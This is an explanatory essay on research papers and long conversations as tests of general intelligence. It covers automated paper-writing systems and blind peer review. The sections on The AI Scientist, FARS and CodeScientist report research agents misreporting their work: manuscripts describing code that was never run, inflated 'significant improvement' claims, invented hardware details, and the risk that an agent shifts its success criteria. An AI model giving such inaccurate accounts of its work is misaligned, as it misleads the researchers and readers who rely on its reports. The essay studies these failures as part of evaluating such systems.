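# Research papers and long conversation as tests of general intelligence in AI

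## The two abilities and how to state them as tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability of a human being, though definitions differ. People judging how close today's systems are to AGI often look for things that earlier systems could not do, such as writing a computer science research paper or keeping up a sensible conversation for a long time. Both seem to require a generally capable mind, because a paper needs a question, experiments and an argument that fit together, and a long conversation can turn to any subject. People disagree about whether either ability is a sign of general intelligence, and they cannot make much progress on that question until each ability is stated as a test that a system can clearly pass or fail.

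The AI systems discussed here are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers first train to predict text. At each training step, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and has to supply that word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Most current products add a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a work routine. An agent is an LLM that uses such tools in repeated steps, running code or searching the web and then responding to the results. In *Has AI Succeeded*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2026) notes the difference between a model and the system that contains it, but mostly ignores it for convenience. The difference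 matters for papers and long conversations because much of the planning and record-keeping they require may happen in the scaffold.

### What the critics said

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. That August, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published one of the best-known critiques of it, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis 2020), in which they gave the model short passages to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are, and GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis concluded that the system wrote fluent English with very little sense of what the words meant, and that incoherence was a constant feature of its output.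 Their passages were only a few sentences long and tested neither extended conversation nor research, but a system that loses track of the subject between two sentences is unlikely to do well at either.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks addressed conversation more directly in the public table of dated predictions he has kept since 1 January 2018. One entry is a conversational agent that carries long-term context and does not easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and kept that date in his review of 1 January 2021, where he also compared GPT-3 to a ouija board.

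The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in *AI and the limits of language* (Noema, 23 August 2022) that LLMs had "the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph". They argued that complex conversation requires active listening, returning to earlier remarks, and holding to a point despite distractions, and that the models had too little memory for any of it. They said a user could expose this weakness by switching languages, making contradictory statements every few minutes, or telling the system that it believes something it never said, and the system would go along. They also made a much larger claim, that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. A system with a better memory would refute their claim about memory but not this larger one.

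Browning and LeCun's "memory" corresponds closely to the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model can't use text that has dropped out of the window unless the scaffold stores it and puts it back.

Research is harder to find in the criticism of those years. After Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus (2022), in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter of 31 May, listed five things that he expected AI to be still unable to do in that year:

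- follow a film and say accurately what is going on in it;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably build bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language;
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check.

Neither a research paper nor a conversation is on the list. The code and the proofs come closest, since each is part of some computer scientists' work. So what critics wrote at the time includes a clear precursor to the conversation test, but only tasks related to the paper test.

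Marcus offered to bet $100,000 on his list, and within days the stake had grown to $500,000, which Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered in the Fortune article *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three, because three separate systems would not count as general. The same worry applies here, since a pipeline that writes papers and a chat product that remembers its users may have little in common beyond a base model. If so, a success for each would be two narrow results.

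### Five bars for a paper

"AI can write a paper" is too vague to be true or false. It leaves open who chose the question, who ran the experiments, who judged the result, and how many bad papers were discarded first. Two people could disagree about it in good faith if one had watched a chatbot produce eight pages with an abstract and a bibliography, and the other had checked the references and found them faulty.

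In his January 2026 review, Brooks observes that the mechanism underneath an LLM produces something that "sounds like an answer", which does not make it accurate. When he asked ChatGPT how to make a program run on Apple's M1 chip, then new, it gave him detailed instructions using functions that did not exist, though their names looked entirely consistent with Apple's others. He credits more recent coding assistants, which have far more checking built around them, with real progress. The same kind of error can occur in many places in a research paper, including the bibliography, which a reader cannot check with a compiler.

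Some facts about publishing are necessary before the bars make sense. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. Referees read each submission and recommend acceptance or rejection, often in blind peer review, where they do not learn who wrote it. The main conference is the selective part. Workshops are smaller meetings, commonly attached to a main conference, that accept a larger share of papers and ask less of them; authors often use them for early or partial results. With that in place, the vague claim divides into five:

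1. The lookalike bar: the system produces a document that has the form of a paper and passes for one at a glance.
2. The workshop bar: a workshop accepts the paper after review.
3. The main-conference bar: a main conference accepts it.
4. The repeat bar: the system's papers win acceptance again and again, and no person picks out the best ones before submission.
5. The uptake bar: specialists build on the work, for instance by using its method or extending its result.

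The repeat bar matters because a system that submits enough weak papers will probably get one accepted. If each paper has a probability p of acceptance and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n papers gets in is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system whose papers each have a 5% chance will get at least one accepted about 64% of the time over 20 submissions. The headline "AI paper accepted" would then be correct, even though referees would reject most of that system's papers. When people choose which papers to submit, the effect is similar but harder for outsiders to detect, because referees never see the discarded papers. A person who can tell which of twenty drafts is sound also supplies one of the skills that the test was meant to find in the machine.

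The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but a system could pass the uptake test without passing the earlier ones, because specialists sometimes build on work that no conference has accepted. When a few referees accept a paper, they are predicting, in limited time, that it will be worth having, and uptake is the outcome they are trying to predict. Uptake is slow, so the evidence of it will be thin for any recent system, however good or bad the work is.

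### Four bars for a conversation

Conversation needs the same treatment, with length and the skill of the judge as the main things that vary:

1. The minutes bar: the system gives sensible replies for several minutes.
2. The lay-judge bar: judges without special training cannot tell it from a person in 5 to 15 minutes.
3. The expert bar: expert judges cannot tell it from a person over several hours.
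4. The weeks bar: the system stays coherent, and remembers what matters, over weeks of contact.

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. Lay and expert judges are separated here because they talk to the system differently. Rapaport borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary user chats, perhaps only once, with no particular interest in exposing the system, while an expert works through a list of suspected weaknesses. Rapaport holds that LLMs have clearly won over the general public but have so far failed to win general acceptance from sceptical experts.

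In Rapaport's account, the friendly user compares the system with other ordinary people, while the expert compares it with an ideally intelligent human who has most or all of the features that experts associate with intelligence. Plenty of real people would fail the expert's comparison, so an expert trial needs human participants who face the same hostile questions for the same number of hours. Otherwise, a failure may show only that the system falls short of a standard that no human meets.

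Rapaport's list of what an intelligent system must be able to do makes the weeks bar more specific. The system must remember what people have told it, what it has said, and what it believed before changing its mind. It must also retrieve information from earlier conversations, and the critics of the early 2020s had their strongest case on this last requirement. On 1 January 2024, Brooks called his prediction half met. He wrote that ChatGPT did not fall into recognisable patterns, but that it had no memory it could update apart from its buffer of recent text (its context window). By January 2026, Rapaport allowed that some LLMs might be able to recall earlier conversations. That is some progress, though staying coherent for a month requires much more than recalling a fact from last month.

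### Humanlike talk and sensible talk

Of the four bars for conversation, the minutes bar and the weeks bar test whether the talk makes sense, while the two bars with judges test whether it resembles a person's. These qualities are easy to confuse, but a system can have either without the other.

Eliza, a 1966 program that matched patterns in the user's typing and returned stock phrases, shows that a program can resemble a human conversational partner while making very little sense. Some users responded to it as though it were a real psychotherapist. Rapaport describes a session in which the user pretended to be Hamlet. Towards the end, the program repeated an earlier comment, which happened to fall next to something relevant, and the user exclaimed that he had never thought of that, though the insight was his own. Rapaport also reprints an exchange from around the start of 2024 in which a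 correspondent asked ChatGPT for an anagram of "threads" and got "struther", which has eight letters and is not a word. When he objected that "threads" contains no u, ChatGPT apologised in perfect English and offered "struther" again, so the conversation was polite but useless.

The opposite case is a system that says at the outset that it is a machine, multiplies two nine-digit numbers instantly, and then keeps a complicated argument straight for a week. A judge would identify it as a machine in the first minute, so it would fail both bars that depend on resemblance to a human, but it might easily clear the weeks bar. A dull or confused person, meanwhile, passes for human without effort.

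Developers have treated sense as a separate quality for some years. According to *Do large language models understand us*, Google tuned its chat model LaMDA on a few thousand sample turns of dialogue labeled for qualities such as "sensibleness" and "specificity". The second label is useful because "that's nice" is a sensible reply to almost anything, and a system could keep giving such replies for hours. Neither label requires anyone to mistake the system for a person. Sense seems more relevant than resemblance to a claim about general intelligence, because whether a judge mistakes a system for a person depends partly on the judge. However, resemblance is much easier to score, since the judge only has to say which speaker is human.

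### What a verdict has to state

A report that a system has passed one of these tests means little unless it gives the model, the date, the amount of human help, the number of attempts, and their cost.

Human help is the detail most often omitted. In 2020 the Guardian ran an essay under GPT-3's name. Brooks pointed out that the model had generated eight blocks of about 500 words each, and that journalists had chosen the order and cut the text to about 1,100 words, roughly a quarter of the output. When Cruise admitted that humans had been stepping in a few percent of the time, Brooks refused to count its taxi service as driverless. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks also counts three separate groups of people who intervene in the running of Waymo's cars. For a paper, the equivalent disclosure covers who chose the topic, who repaired the code when it crashed, and who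 removed the references that did not exist.

Reporting only some attempts can mislead in either direction. Marcus and Davis found that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right once they rewrote it as a multiple-choice item with a long introduction, so an optimist could report only the success and a sceptic only the failure. Their paper *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* is a decent model of disclosure. It lists 157 tests from August 2020, names the colleague who ran them, and gives the settings that controlled how much randomness went into the replies. However, Marcus and Davis had first tried their prompts on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, dropped the ones it handled reasonably, and kept no record of those. The 157 results therefore show that the failures were real, but not how common failures were.

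If a paper costs a fixed sum to generate and one in twenty is accepted, each accepted paper costs twenty times that sum, not counting the referees' time. A comparison with human researchers also needs equal resources on both sides. One open forecast in the investor-run State of AI Report is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research with equal time and compute while setting its own agenda. The forecast is unusually precise because it specifies the opponent, the resources and the amount of human direction, but it doesn't define what counts as a win.

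A verdict should include the model and the date because these systems can change while people are using them. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a blog post from March 2022, repeated a question about Donald Trump's tweets that GPT-3 had earlier answered with nonsense about the prices of corn and krill. This time the model answered sensibly, and identically on every try, that there was no known reason for the correlation. Whether OpenAI had improved the model or someone had patched the answers, the old verdict no longer described the product. Tests of memory over weeks are the most exposed to this problem, since a provider can swap the model halfway through and keep the name. Another forecast in the State of AI Report guards against this. It concerns an agent that fails half as often at unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, and it requires that the underlying model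 stay the same throughout.

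## How an automated system produces a paper

The easiest way to see how much people help is to follow one paper through the system that made it. The AI Scientist is the best system for this because its developers, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers in Canada and Britain, have published so many records of its internal steps. It is a scaffold around several LLMs, and it works only on machine learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn from data, because experiments there usually run entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper in Nature, describes four phases: finding an idea, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. One pass takes from several hours to more than 15.

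The system has two versions. In the earlier, template-based version, a person supplies working code for a simple experiment and the system modifies it. The later, template-free version writes its own code from the start. This version produced the paper discussed here, "Compositional Regularization", which scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025.

### Finding an idea

People gave the system the workshop's theme, disappointing results in deep learning. The system then built up an archive of ideas by repeatedly showing the LLM the proposals so far and asking for a different one. The LLM could revise each proposal over several rounds, and had to search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, at least once before finalising it.

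Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer version of the Nature paper by the same team, print the record that came out. It concerns compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" may still fail at "jump twice". Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. The proposal was to reduce this sum instead:

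loss + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as the network's internal representations depart from an expected compositional structure, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The record also listed test datasets, methods to compare against, risks, and a prediction of "significant improvements". The finished paper, whose subtitle begins "Unexpected Obstacles", reported a negative result.

The system discards ideas that are too close to existing work. In the template-based version, an LLM searches for up to ten rounds, sees the top ten results for each query, and can call an idea novel if it has found no paper that overlaps significantly. "Novel" therefore means only that a short search found no close match, and a search with the wrong keywords can miss earlier work even when the idea is very old.

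Lu and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures. For this paper, people addressed that problem by choosing one of 25 ideas, after considering whether each fitted the workshop and whether current LLMs could carry it out. They intervened more for another submission, on detecting crop pests. They rewrote the prompt to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, chose suitable datasets themselves, and selected one of 136 ideas.

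### Searching over experiments

A programmer who writes one script and keeps patching it can get stuck with a bad early choice. Tree search avoids this by keeping every attempt and letting work continue from any of them. Each attempt is a node in the tree, and each revision of it is a child node.

To make a node, an LLM writes a short plan and a program, and the system runs the program. If the program crashes, the system stores the error message and labels the node "buggy". If it runs successfully, a second program plots the results, and a model that can read images inspects the plots. The node is also labeled "buggy" if the plots have problems such as missing legends or misleading axes. The system then picks several nodes to extend at once. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it picks the most promising working node, which an LLM chooses based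 on the scores, the course of training and the plots.

Yamada and colleagues print records from another run, in which the system tried to keep an image classifier from learning shortcuts. Classifiers often do this. If most of the 3s in a set of training images are red, for example, a network may learn to answer "3" whenever it sees red. The system added a penalty, λ‖∂ℓ/∂α‖², to the loss ℓ, where α blends each image between colour and grey. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂α measures how much the loss changes when the colour changes slightly, so the penalty is large for a network that relies on colour. The system scored each attempt by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across 20 combinations of digit and colour.

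Three nodes in the first stage reached 69.6%, 94.9% and 95.6%. A system with only one line of work might have spent the rest of its budget improving the first of these, whereas tree search can abandon it and branch from the third. The search went through four stages, and at the end of each one an LLM chose the best node as the starting point for the next:

1. Preliminary investigation, which ends when a basic version runs.
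2. Tuning of settings such as the learning rate. Here the system also added a second dataset, of coloured clothing images.
3. The main research agenda, which continues until the computing budget runs out. The system refined the method and added photographs with warm and cool tints.
4. Ablations, experiments that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. One of them varied how α changed during training.

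The second-stage results should have made a researcher hesitate. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on the digits from 94.4% to 95.4%, but accuracy on the clothing images fell slightly, from 31.5% to 31.1%. The search still went on to build a more elaborate version. In summarizing the first stage, an LLM had also called the 69.6% result a "significant improvement", although it listed the two nodes near 95% in the same summary.

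A larger weakness is that a node avoids the "buggy" label if its program runs and the plots look right, even if the program doesn't test the hypothesis. An LLM also comments on the code, but Lu and colleagues still count incorrect implementations of the main idea among the common failures. In one paper from the template-based version, a branch of the network was supposed to work on an enlarged version of its input, but the code used only the first two dimensions of that version. This left the input effectively the same size, and the program still ran without crashing.

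*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper about a rival system called SAGE, gives more serious examples from the template-free AI Scientist, in which manuscripts misdescribed the code in ways a reader would have had no reason to suspect. One manuscript described simulating particle collisions with the standard programs MadGraph and Pythia, but the code fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. Another described a quantum computing experiment in the Qiskit toolkit with a model of hardware noise, but the code used a different toolkit and had no noise model.

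People limited each node of the search to one hour of running time, set the total budget, and supplied a prompt with ten example datasets. For "Compositional Regularization" they also chose one experimental run out of eight. They rejected runs whose code had errors or whose design did not faithfully reflect the hypothesis, so the most important check on the experiments was partly human.

### Writing and self-review

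Throughout the experiments, the system keeps a journal of code, results and comments, which an LLM condenses for the writing phase. In the template-based version, a coding assistant then fills in, section by section, a blank conference template in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most computer science papers. The system has up to five rounds to fix errors that prevent the file from being converted to a PDF. The template-free version drafts the whole LaTeX file and revises it over several rounds, using comments from a LaTeX checker and from a model that compares each figure with its caption.

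The references come from a separate search of up to 20 rounds. In each round the system queries Semantic Scholar, compares the results with the manuscript, and writes a reason for citing each candidate paper. This ties the bibliography to a database of real papers, but inaccurate citations are still among the system's common failures. It can also invent other small facts. Yamada and colleagues checked the paper with the enlarged-input error and found that its main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly. But the paper also stated that the experiments ran on V100 graphics processors, when they had run on H100s and the system had no way to determine which it was using.

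At this stage, people chose one write-up of "Compositional Regularization" out of 24. They looked for question marks in place of citations, file paths in place of figures, duplicate figures and violations of the page limit. Yamada and colleagues give the same counts for all three papers that the team submitted:

| Paper | Ideas to choose from | Experimental runs | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional Regularization | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
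| Label Noise Calibration | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest Detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The team correctly points out that nobody edited the three papers, and that without filtering the system would have produced the same three along with many others, at a higher total cost. This supports the claim that a machine wrote them. However, people had removed the weaker candidates at three separate points, which the repeat bar does not allow.

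In the last phase, self-review, an LLM reads the PDF and writes five reviews in the format of a major conference, and another call to the model combines them into a decision. Because the reviewer reads the PDF but not the code, it can object to a weak argument but can't check whether the reported experiment took place.

### How FARS divides the work

The company Analemma built the FARS system to run continuously and to keep its weak papers as well as its good ones. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages (ideation, planning, experiment and writing) that pass files to one another through a shared workspace.

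In the ideation stage, one agent searches the literature and drafts proposals, a second criticizes them, and a third accepts them, rejects them or returns them for revision. After repeated failures, the system proceeds with its best draft, even if the third agent never accepted it.

The planning stage has no real counterpart in The AI Scientist. Tang and colleagues say that current models fail at long research tasks in two ways: they attempt everything in a single pass, and they declare the work finished after a shallow attempt. FARS therefore turns each proposal into a machine-readable plan, a structured file that software can check, with five kinds of task in a fixed order:

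1. set up the software;
2. run the existing methods that will serve as a comparison;
3. run the main experiments;
4. decide whether the results support going further;
5. carry out deeper analysis.

A program checks the file for missing fields and wrong ordering, then hands out the tasks one at a time. The fourth task addresses the problem in the colour example, where the search kept building after a mixed result. If the main experiments don't support the hypothesis, FARS can skip the analysis and write up a negative result.

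FARS also separates running experiments from checking them. An agent that does both can quietly change the criteria for success and then report that it met them. The experiment agent first writes a plan for carrying out a task, and an independent review agent checks the plan against the proposal until it approves. Afterwards the experiment agent assesses its own work, and ordinary software confirms that the required output files exist. The file check is reliable but limited, since a complete set of files can contain the results of a badly designed experiment.

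Before drafting begins, an analysis agent prepares a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments, files, figures and literature that support it. A separate writing agent works from the blueprint, and later checks trace the numbers in the text back to the saved results. This process is meant to stop the writing agent from adding claims just because they sound good. It probably reduces invention, but human reviewers who compared the papers with their code still found references to nonexistent work and descriptions of methods that were not in the code.

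The first public run of FARS lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers for about $186,000, or about $1,120 each. The total covers renting graphics processors and using LLMs, but not the salaries of the people who built the system. FARS produced a paper about every two and a half hours on average, but a single study can take days, since the system runs many projects side by side on a cluster of 160 processors.

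People made some decisions. They gave FARS nine starting topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, but let it go beyond them, and 94 of the 166 papers did. They limited it to AI research that needed no human annotators and set a computing budget for each project. Analemma put all 166 papers on a public page, without the selection that preceded the workshop submissions. Before it also sent a few of them to a preprint archive, people checked the facts and citations but did not change the ideas, experiments or results.

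### An early outside test, and what changed

The first version of The AI Scientist appeared in 2024, with a claimed cost of about $15 per paper. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) reported what they believed was the first comprehensive independent test of the system. They had to write a working experiment in a special format and supply two starting ideas about saving energy, although they had expected only to give the system a prompt and wait. They chose a simple film recommender for the experiment. The system added ten ideas and classified all twelve as novel, including micro-batching (a well-known training technique) and a starting idea they had taken from recent papers.

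Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. It often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. The other seven became manuscripts, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. The median manuscript had five references, and one had the placeholder "Conclusions Here" in place of its conclusions. In one experiment, the system was meant to try four values of a setting but never changed it from the first. In another, it presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up. Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

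The LLM cost $42, or $6 per manuscript. People also spent about 25 hours on the template, the starting ideas and the checking, or roughly 3.5 hours per manuscript. The $6 excludes computing hardware, so it is not comparable with the $1,120 for FARS.

The 42% figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve experiments, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 72%. Beel and colleagues also used only one dataset, one research area and one LLM, GPT-4o from May 2024. But the developers' own figures do not suggest that the test was unfair. In Yamada and colleagues' template-based runs, GPT-4o turned 43 of 154 ideas into complete papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 81 of 154, although some of the other ideas failed because of LaTeX errors rather than failed experiments. A different system from the same period did no better. *CodeScientist* (2025) reports that 59% of the experiments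 planned by the system of that name never became working programs, even with people involved at five steps.

Later systems changed most in how they handle crashes. The first AI Scientist retried a failed experiment up to four times. The template-free version can return to a crashed node or continue from another one, and it no longer needs a person to write the starting code. *EXP-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on AI experiments, traced 29% of failures during execution to missing or badly configured software and another 24% to errors in scripts, such as a wrong model name. To reduce such failures, FARS gives its agents a base of large software packages that they cannot alter and stored copies of common models and datasets.

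SAGE, the system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, considers several possible causes when an experiment fails. On twelve topics it scored 52.0, against 24.8 for the system it was built on and 48.2 for the template-free AI Scientist. An LLM scored the papers, and a topic without a paper counted as zero, so a system could raise its score a lot just by finishing more papers. SAGE's analysis of results remained weak.

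Crashes were easier to handle than false statements about programs that ran successfully, because a crash produces an error message that the system can act on. CodeScientist occasionally reported results that turned out to be untrue when someone read the code closely, and finding these errors took a great deal of human work.

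## Judging the papers by blind peer review

Finding the errors in a machine-written paper takes expert labour, which computer science conferences already provide through peer review. A developer can submit the paper as any researcher would and wait for the referees' decision.

### How a conference reaches a decision

Software matches each submitted paper to referees with suitable expertise. At NeurIPS, one of the three leading machine learning conferences along with ICLR and ICML, each referee scores the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives it an overall score, and states how confident they are. Main conferences usually let the authors answer the reviews in a rebuttal. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reviews in a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. Organisers can also desk-reject a paper, which means turning it away before this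 process is complete, usually because someone broke a rule.

Many referees are authors who are required to review. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for every submission, and those with four or more submissions must review or help to organise the conference.

Lu and colleagues describe blind review as perhaps the fairest test of their system, and compare it to a Turing test for AI scientists. The referees have no stake in the system and apply the same standard that they apply to people. They also don't know which papers the system wrote, so they can't be prejudiced against them. The test also works for open-ended research, where there are no known answers to check the results against.

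### Three papers at a workshop

The team behind The AI Scientist submitted three of the system's papers for blind peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on disappointing results in deep learning. The conference leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board all gave permission. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team chose what it thought were the best papers from the system's output, allowing for some diversity. After discussion with the organisers, it limited the number to three to avoid overburdening the referees.

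The workshop's referees reviewed 43 papers, knowing that some were machine-written but not which ones. "Compositional Regularization" received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 meant a good paper. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two machine-written papers did not reach the acceptance threshold.

No conference published the paper. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw anything that passed, because researchers had not yet decided whether machine-written papers belong in the same venues as human ones. The organisers therefore never wrote a meta-review. Sakana AI concedes that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage, though they told the team they would very probably have accepted it. The system therefore passed only the referees' part of the workshop's review process.

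That bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the ICLR main conference accepted 32%. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one gets in 97% of the time, and at most one about 22% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly disappointing for papers of average workshop quality, but could easily be due to chance. The team did not claim more than this. Its members reviewed all three papers as if for the main conference and concluded that none was good enough.

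They also found problems that the referees' scores did not reflect. The paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network for sequences, to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors' 1997 article. It described its central penalty so unclearly that a reader could mistake which part of the network the penalty applied to, and gave no convincing reason the penalty should help. The worst problem was in the code, which drew training and test problems at random from the same generator without removing duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

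A test set should contain problems the network has not seen. Otherwise the network can score well by remembering answers, and the paper was about whether networks can handle new combinations. The workshop's referees judged the manuscript, but an overlap between training and test problems shows up only when someone examines the program or its data. The developers did this and, to their credit, published what they found.

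The choice of workshop is also open to objection, because a venue for disappointing results suits a system whose ideas often fail. Sakana AI replies that science badly needs a place to publish negative findings. This is true, but a negative finding is useful only if the experiment was sound. A method can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug, and a referee who reads only the manuscript will struggle to tell which.

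### A main-conference paper with human help

A few months later, the company Intology reported that its research agent, Zochi, had a paper accepted to the main conference of ACL 2025, the leading meeting for research on language processing. The announcement appears in the LessWrong post *zochi publishes a paper*. Zochi's paper was about weaknesses in the safeguards of language models, and its meta-review score of 4 placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about one in five, so this was a much harder test than the workshop.

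The announcement calls Zochi the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a conference of this rank, but the same text lists a good deal of human work:

- people chose the general research area;
- they made the figures, formatted citations and fixed small errors in the writing;
- they reviewed the paper internally over several rounds and verified all the results and code before submission;
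- they wrote the rebuttal themselves, without using Zochi.

The third item, the human check, matters more than the figures because a careful check can keep papers whose claims don't match their code, like those described in the previous section, from reaching the referees. Zochi deserves most of the credit if the people at Intology found nothing to correct, but the acceptance is partly a result of their judgment if they would have held back a paper that failed the check.

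The rebuttal matters too, because an author has to understand an objection and answer it. People handled the rebuttal for Zochi, and the ICLR workshop had none, so neither case tested whether a system can defend its own work.

Lu and colleagues, who built a competing system, describe Zochi's papers as human-AI collaboration and say people steered its experiments. Intology says people intervened only while preparing the manuscript. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of Zochi, since Intology used an earlier one for its ICLR 2025 workshop papers. Outsiders could not resolve the disagreement because Zochi was not openly available.

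A third system, Carl, shows that acceptance can mean little. Its papers went to the Tiny Papers track at ICLR 2025, which aims to be inclusive and has lower requirements than an ordinary workshop. The track accepted them even though the referees, on average, recommended rejection. The AI Scientist, by contrast, received good reviews but no acceptance. People had also written the related-work section and polished the language in Carl's papers.

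### Has a fully automated paper gone further?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of a main conference accepting a paper that a system produced without human help beyond supplying a topic. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) includes a selective table of evaluations that lists only The AI Scientist and Zochi under end-to-end research with blind review. An unannounced case may exist, and authors have a reason to keep quiet because ICLR now desk-rejects papers that make extensive use of LLMs without disclosing it. ICML's rules also prevent a system from submitting entirely alone, because somebody has to serve as the reciprocal reviewer.

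Venues that welcome AI authors provide larger samples. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports on ICAIS 2025, where three AI reviewers assessed each paper and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 26 of 82 AI-generated papers (31.7%) and 16 of 32 human-written ones (50%). The gap of 18 percentage points has a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 38, so it could be due to chance. It is also unclear how this new venue's standards compare with those of ICLR or ACL. Still, these results are more useful than another report of a single accepted paper, because they include the rejections.

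Some recent claims involve no conference decision. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google Cloud system whose papers "clear the acceptance bar of top-tier AI venues". The evidence is that two AI reviewers gave the papers higher average scores than accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. Those scores may well be informative, but they are predictions of what a conference would decide.

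### How much of a decision is luck

To measure the consistency of its peer review, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021, when the test covered about 10% of submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the findings, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had run the process again.

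The last two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of the same 1,000 papers, and they agree on 125 acceptances. Each has then accepted 125 papers that the other rejected, so they disagree on 250 papers, a quarter of the total. Two committees that each chose 250 papers at random would agree on about 63 acceptances. The referees therefore detect something about quality, since they agree on about twice as many acceptances as they would by chance, but the outcome for a paper near the borderline depends heavily on who reads it.

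Rejections were more stable than acceptances. By the figures that Lu and colleagues give for 2021, one committee accepted about 17% of the papers that the other rejected. That average includes near misses, so a very poor paper must have had a smaller chance. But a developer who submits many mediocre papers could get one accepted even if each has only a small chance.

This is partly because referees have too much to read. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the growth in submissions has made it harder to match papers with qualified people, so inexperienced researchers and non-specialists write many of the reviews. NeurIPS asks referees to examine a paper's main arguments but does not expect even a well-matched referee to verify every line.

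Human authors face the same randomness in peer review, so it doesn't make the test unfair to machines. But a human researcher usually has many papers over several years, and luck tends to even out across them. Only a handful of review decisions are public for each of these AI systems.

### What one acceptance is worth

The repeat bar exists because a system that submits enough weak papers will probably get one accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, for example, ten submissions give about a 65% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

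The AI Scientist avoided the worst form of this problem by reporting all three of its submissions. Even so, one acceptance in three is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, the exact 95% confidence interval. At a true rate of 0.8%, a system would have a 2.5% chance of getting at least one of three papers accepted, and at 90.6% it would have the same chance of getting at most one accepted.

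Moreover, people had selected these three papers, so the interval applies only if later submissions go through the same human filter. The rate for unfiltered papers is presumably lower, but three selected papers provide no way to estimate how much lower.

Zochi's result has a similar weakness, because people chose its only entry. Intology says that it submitted only one paper because it considered that one valuable enough to publish, which also limited the work for referees. On its own, one acceptance from one submission is weak evidence of the system's success rate, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The high meta-review score is better evidence than the acceptance alone, because a borderline paper could more easily have been accepted by luck.

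### Referees who use AI

Blind review also relies on a person reading the paper. ICML divided its 2026 referees between two policies. Policy A banned LLMs, while Policy B allowed referees to use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews. No referee who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

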